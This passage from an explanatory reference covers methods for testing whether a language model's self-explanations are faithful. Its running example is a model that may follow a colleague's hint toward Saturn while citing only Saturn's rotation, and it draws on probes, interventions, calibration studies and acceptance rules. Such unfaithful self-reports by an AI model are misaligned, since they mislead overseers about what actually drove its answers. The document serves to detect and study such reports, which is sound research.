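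Tests of self-explanations can fail through mistakes, noise or bias. Eftekharizadeh's misaligned patch was a mistake because it pasted activations onto the wrong words. A model nearly evenly split between Saturn and Jupiter produces noise. A phrase search that counts every mention of the colleague as an admission of influence is biased, and running it on ten thousand more replies would not make its results match a stricter judge's.

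Kamp (2026), in *Interpreting the Methods that Interpret Language Models*, reports that methods that score how much each input word contributed to a model's prediction also tend to disagree, and traces the differences to systematic biases in both the models and the methods. Kamp also found that common metrics of these methods' faithfulness can capture unintended effects, especially when a model performs its task poorly, so the metrics may not settle which method is most faithful.

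Reijula and Blanco Sequeiros recommend comparing the disputed methods step by step, from the raw data to the final claim, instead of collecting more of the same data. For a probe and an intervention, the comparison would cover the prompts, the token, the layer, the size of the edit and the rule for counting a result as positive. If the probe reads layer 20 and the intervention alters layer 5, moving both to the same layer is more informative than doubling the number of questions.

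They also point out that it is usually easier to miss a phenomenon than to detect it, because one false assumption can be enough to hide it. Researchers who report a negative result therefore need to show that their procedure would have found the effect if it existed. This asymmetry is weaker for activation interventions, because disturbing a model almost anywhere can change its output, so a positive result also needs a check, such as a variable-specific null.

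Some disagreements last because the researchers are answering different questions. In one psychology experiment, people who had read words associated with old age walked away more slowly. A later team timed the walks automatically and found the effect only when the experimenters knew what to expect. Reijula and Blanco Sequeiros imagine the original researcher accepting this result but replying that the original claim was about different conditions. Such a reply can be fair, but it can also protect any claim from refutation. Researchers testing self-explanations can limit this by stating in advance which token, contrast and kind of influence their claim is about.

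### Eight patterns of results

The following table is this reference's own synthesis. It concerns one claim, that the colleague's hint helped to produce the answer (B), and three tests of it:

- Behaviour: deleting the hint changes the answer more often than simply repeating the question does.
- Probe: a probe finds the recommendation in the activations when the model answers.
- Intervention: replacing the activations that carry the recommendation changes the answer.

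| Behaviour | Probe | Intervention | Possible readings | Next test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| + | + | + | The hint helped to produce the answer, or all three tests respond to the word "Saturn" or the letter "B" | Use the sentence about the poster of Saturn, and change the option letters |
| + | + | − | The hint acts through another site, or the edit was too weak | Replace all the hint's activations, then narrow down the site |
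| + | − | + | The probe missed the form in which the model encodes the hint, or the edit disrupted the answer generally | Train a new probe at the altered site, and compare the edit with a matched control |
| + | − | − | The hint acts through something neither internal test examined, or deleting it changed the prompt in another way | Replace the hint with a neutral sentence of the same length |
| − | + | + | The model used the hint but another cause was enough for (B), or the edit activated a dormant pathway | Remove the other cause as well, and patch in whole activations from natural runs |
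| − | + | − | The model encoded the hint without using it, or both other tests missed a small effect | Measure the probability of (B), and try a hint that is known to work |
| − | − | + | The edit disrupted the answer for an unrelated reason, or another cause hid the hint's influence | Use a control of the same size that does not carry the recommendation |
| − | − | − | The hint had no effect, or none of the tests was sensitive enough | Try all three tests on a hint that is known to work |

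The researcher should not decide between rows by counting plus signs, because some results are stronger evidence than others. In the earlier example, a positive probe result had a likelihood ratio of only 1.06, while a negative result had a ratio of 0.5, which is stronger evidence. If the other two tests are positive, each with a ratio of 4, the probability of the claim is 0.88 with a positive probe result and 0.77 with a negative one. The researcher should believe the claim in both cases, but a negative result is a reason to check the probe and the intervention.

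The fifth row is easy to misread, for the same reason as the example of the rejected applicant's biology degree. If the question's metadata also lists (B) as the answer, deleting the hint might not change the model's answer, even though the hint influenced the model.

How a pattern of results bears on a self-explanation depends on what the model said. If the model cited only Saturn's rotation, good evidence that the hint affected the answer shows only that the explanation left out a cause. If the model said "I followed the colleague's recommendation", the pattern in the sixth row counts against that explanation, because the model seems to have represented the recommendation without following it.

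### Calibration on known causes

Several of the next tests require a case where the researcher already knows the cause. Calibrating a method means trying it on such cases to measure how often it is right. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) calibrated self-explanations using the imaginary people described earlier, whose random preferences they had trained into GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini.

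Each weight was between −100 and +100. Suppose that one of these people, Macbeth, is buying a flat and gives natural light a weight of 80 and floor area a weight of −30. On scales from 0 to 1, one flat has 0.5 for light and 0.9 for area, and another has 0.4 and 0.1. Ignoring the other attributes, their scores are:

- first flat: 80 × 0.5 − 30 × 0.9 = 13
- second flat: 80 × 0.4 − 30 × 0.1 = 29

Macbeth chooses the second. The researchers trained the models on 50 such choices for each person.

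Training does not always produce the intended cause, so the researchers checked. They had each model make 5,000 new choices and used the results to estimate the weights it had learned. These correlated with the intended weights at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini. The researchers then compared the models' reports with the learned weights, since those were what drove the choices:

| | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
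|---|---|---|
| Original model, not trained on the preferences | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Trained on the preferences | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Also trained on accurate reports about other people | 0.74 | 0.75 |

A correlation of 0.54 means that the reports account for about 29% of the variation in the weights, and 0.74 means about 55%. The highest correlation the researchers know of for human reports of this kind is about 0.80. However, correlation does not measure whether the reported weights are the right size, so a model that reported exactly half of every weight would still score 1.

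Plunkett and colleagues do not claim that the models used introspection to find the weights. How the models produce their reports matters less for calibration than for a theory of introspection, because the reports can be accurate even if nobody knows the mechanism. The mechanism does matter when researchers apply the reports to a new kind of case, and Plunkett and colleagues tested only preferences among attributes.

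The same approach could calibrate probes and interventions, though researchers would need an open model because GPT-4o's activations are not public. To find shared errors, they should apply every method to the same cases, with and without the planted cause. Suppose two methods each miss the cause in 20 of the 100 cases that contain it. If their errors are independent, both should miss it in about four cases. If both miss it in 15, a second negative result adds almost no evidence that the cause is absent. When one method misses the cause, the other also misses it with probability 15 / 20 = 0.75. If the methods are independent on cases without the cause, and each is correctly negative in 80% of them, the second negative has a likelihood ratio of 0.75 / 0.8, or 0.94. The ratio would be 0.25 if their misses were also independent.

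The choice of known cases limits what calibration can show. A preference that comes from training may influence a model differently from a hint in its prompt. For the planet case, better examples would be hints that the model reliably follows and hints that it reliably ignores. But hints found with a behavioural test cannot serve as an independent check on that test.

### Three rules for accepting a claim

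Calibration measures how reliable the methods are, but researchers still need a rule for deciding when the evidence is good enough. Three recent proposals each give such a rule for claims about mechanisms inside models, and they treat disagreement between methods differently.

Mechanistic Validity places "Triangulated" fourth on a scale of five verdicts. To earn this verdict, researchers must state the assumptions of at least two methods, show that the result holds beyond the original setting, and identify at least three testable predictions, two of them confirmed by different methods. They must also report how much the components found by each method overlap. One measure is the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of components found by both methods divided by the number found by at least one. If one method finds ten components, another finds eight and they share six, the similarity is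 6 / 12 = 0.5.

The six shared components form the robust core, which has more support than the rest. Partial disagreement therefore narrows the claim to this core, but disagreement about the core itself lowers the verdict to "Mechanistically supported".

Long (2025), in *Triangulation as an Acceptance Rule for Multilingual Mechanistic Interpretability*, proposes a stricter procedure for circuits, which are sets of components that researchers think carry out some computation. It has three main requirements:

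- Necessity: disabling the circuit weakens the behaviour by at least a set amount.
- Sufficiency: copying in the circuit's activations from an input with a different meaning moves the behaviour in the predicted direction by at least a set amount.
- Invariance: the effects hold across languages and styles, and copying activations between inputs with the same meaning changes little.

Researchers sample many interventions and calculate the share that turn out as predicted. They accept the circuit only if this share passes a threshold overall and in every language or style tested. They choose the threshold by applying the procedure to placebo circuits, such as random ones, and making sure that few pass. Long presents this as a plan for experiments and does not report results.

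The single score could hide a failure. If 600 of 1,000 interventions copy activations between inputs with the same meaning, a circuit that does nothing will pass all 600. A circuit that passes those but fails half of the other 400 would still score 0.8. Placebos help set the threshold above 0.6, but researchers should also report the results for each requirement separately. All of Long's evidence also comes from interventions, so a circuit could pass Long's rule without being triangulated as Mechanistic Validity defines it.

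Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, do not offer a threshold. They argue that each kind of study supports only certain claims, which they arrange on a ladder devised by the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Their example is a model's refusal of harmful requests:

| Level | Question | What a positive result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Association | Do certain activations predict refusal? | Someone can decode refusal from this layer |
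| Intervention | Does changing these activations change refusal? | Changing them affects refusal on the prompts tested |
| Counterfactual | For a prompt that the model answered, what change would have made it refuse? | That change would have caused a refusal in this case |

Evidence at one level does not establish a claim at the next, so a successful probe and a failed steering experiment need not conflict. Distinguishing these levels can resolve some apparent disagreements, but not a conflict between two interventions that test the same effect. Joshi and colleagues add that several explanations may fit all the available evidence. They compare this to two iron filings, one magnetised and one not, that look and weigh the same but can be told apart with a magnet.

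### Adapting the rules to self-explanations

An explanation such as "I chose (B) because Saturn spins fast" is usually a counterfactual claim about one answer. Joshi and colleagues consider such claims largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. Researchers can rerun a model on the same prompt with the same random choices and change only one thing, but they often don't know which change to the activations would remove only the belief that Saturn spins fast. A planted hint avoids much of this problem because researchers can change its words.

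The rules for mechanisms also make demands that don't fit self-explanations:

| Demand in a rule for mechanisms | Why it fits badly | A better demand |
|---|---|---|
| Different methods find the same components | A self-explanation names reasons and seldom names components | Different methods agree on which reasons affected the answer |
| The mechanism appears in other models | The explanation is about one model's answer | The effect recurs when researchers repeat or slightly reword the question |
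| Disabling the mechanism weakens the behaviour | Another reason may be enough to keep the answer the same | Remove reasons separately and together, and measure changes in probability |
| Placebo circuits usually fail | A false explanation may name a reason that sounds right | Plausible explanations that are known to be false usually fail |
| The claimed mechanism passes the tests | An explanation can mislead by what it leaves out | Researchers also look for strong causes that it does not mention |

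Even the demand in the second row needs care, because a model may choose Saturn for different reasons when someone rewords the question. An explanation can therefore be right about one answer and wrong about another. If an explanation fails on a reworded question, that is strong evidence against a general claim such as "I ignore colleagues' opinions", but only weak evidence against an explanation of a single choice.

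Meeting these requirements does not show that the explanation depends on the cause it names. Researchers need to test that link separately if they want to treat the model's explanations as testimony.

A single verdict of "accepted" or "rejected" would hide most of this. In the planet case, a researcher might find that the hint changed the answer and that rotation had a small effect of its own. The explanation would then be partly right about the causes but wrong to leave one out. The researcher might also find that no intervention showed whether the explanation depended on either cause.
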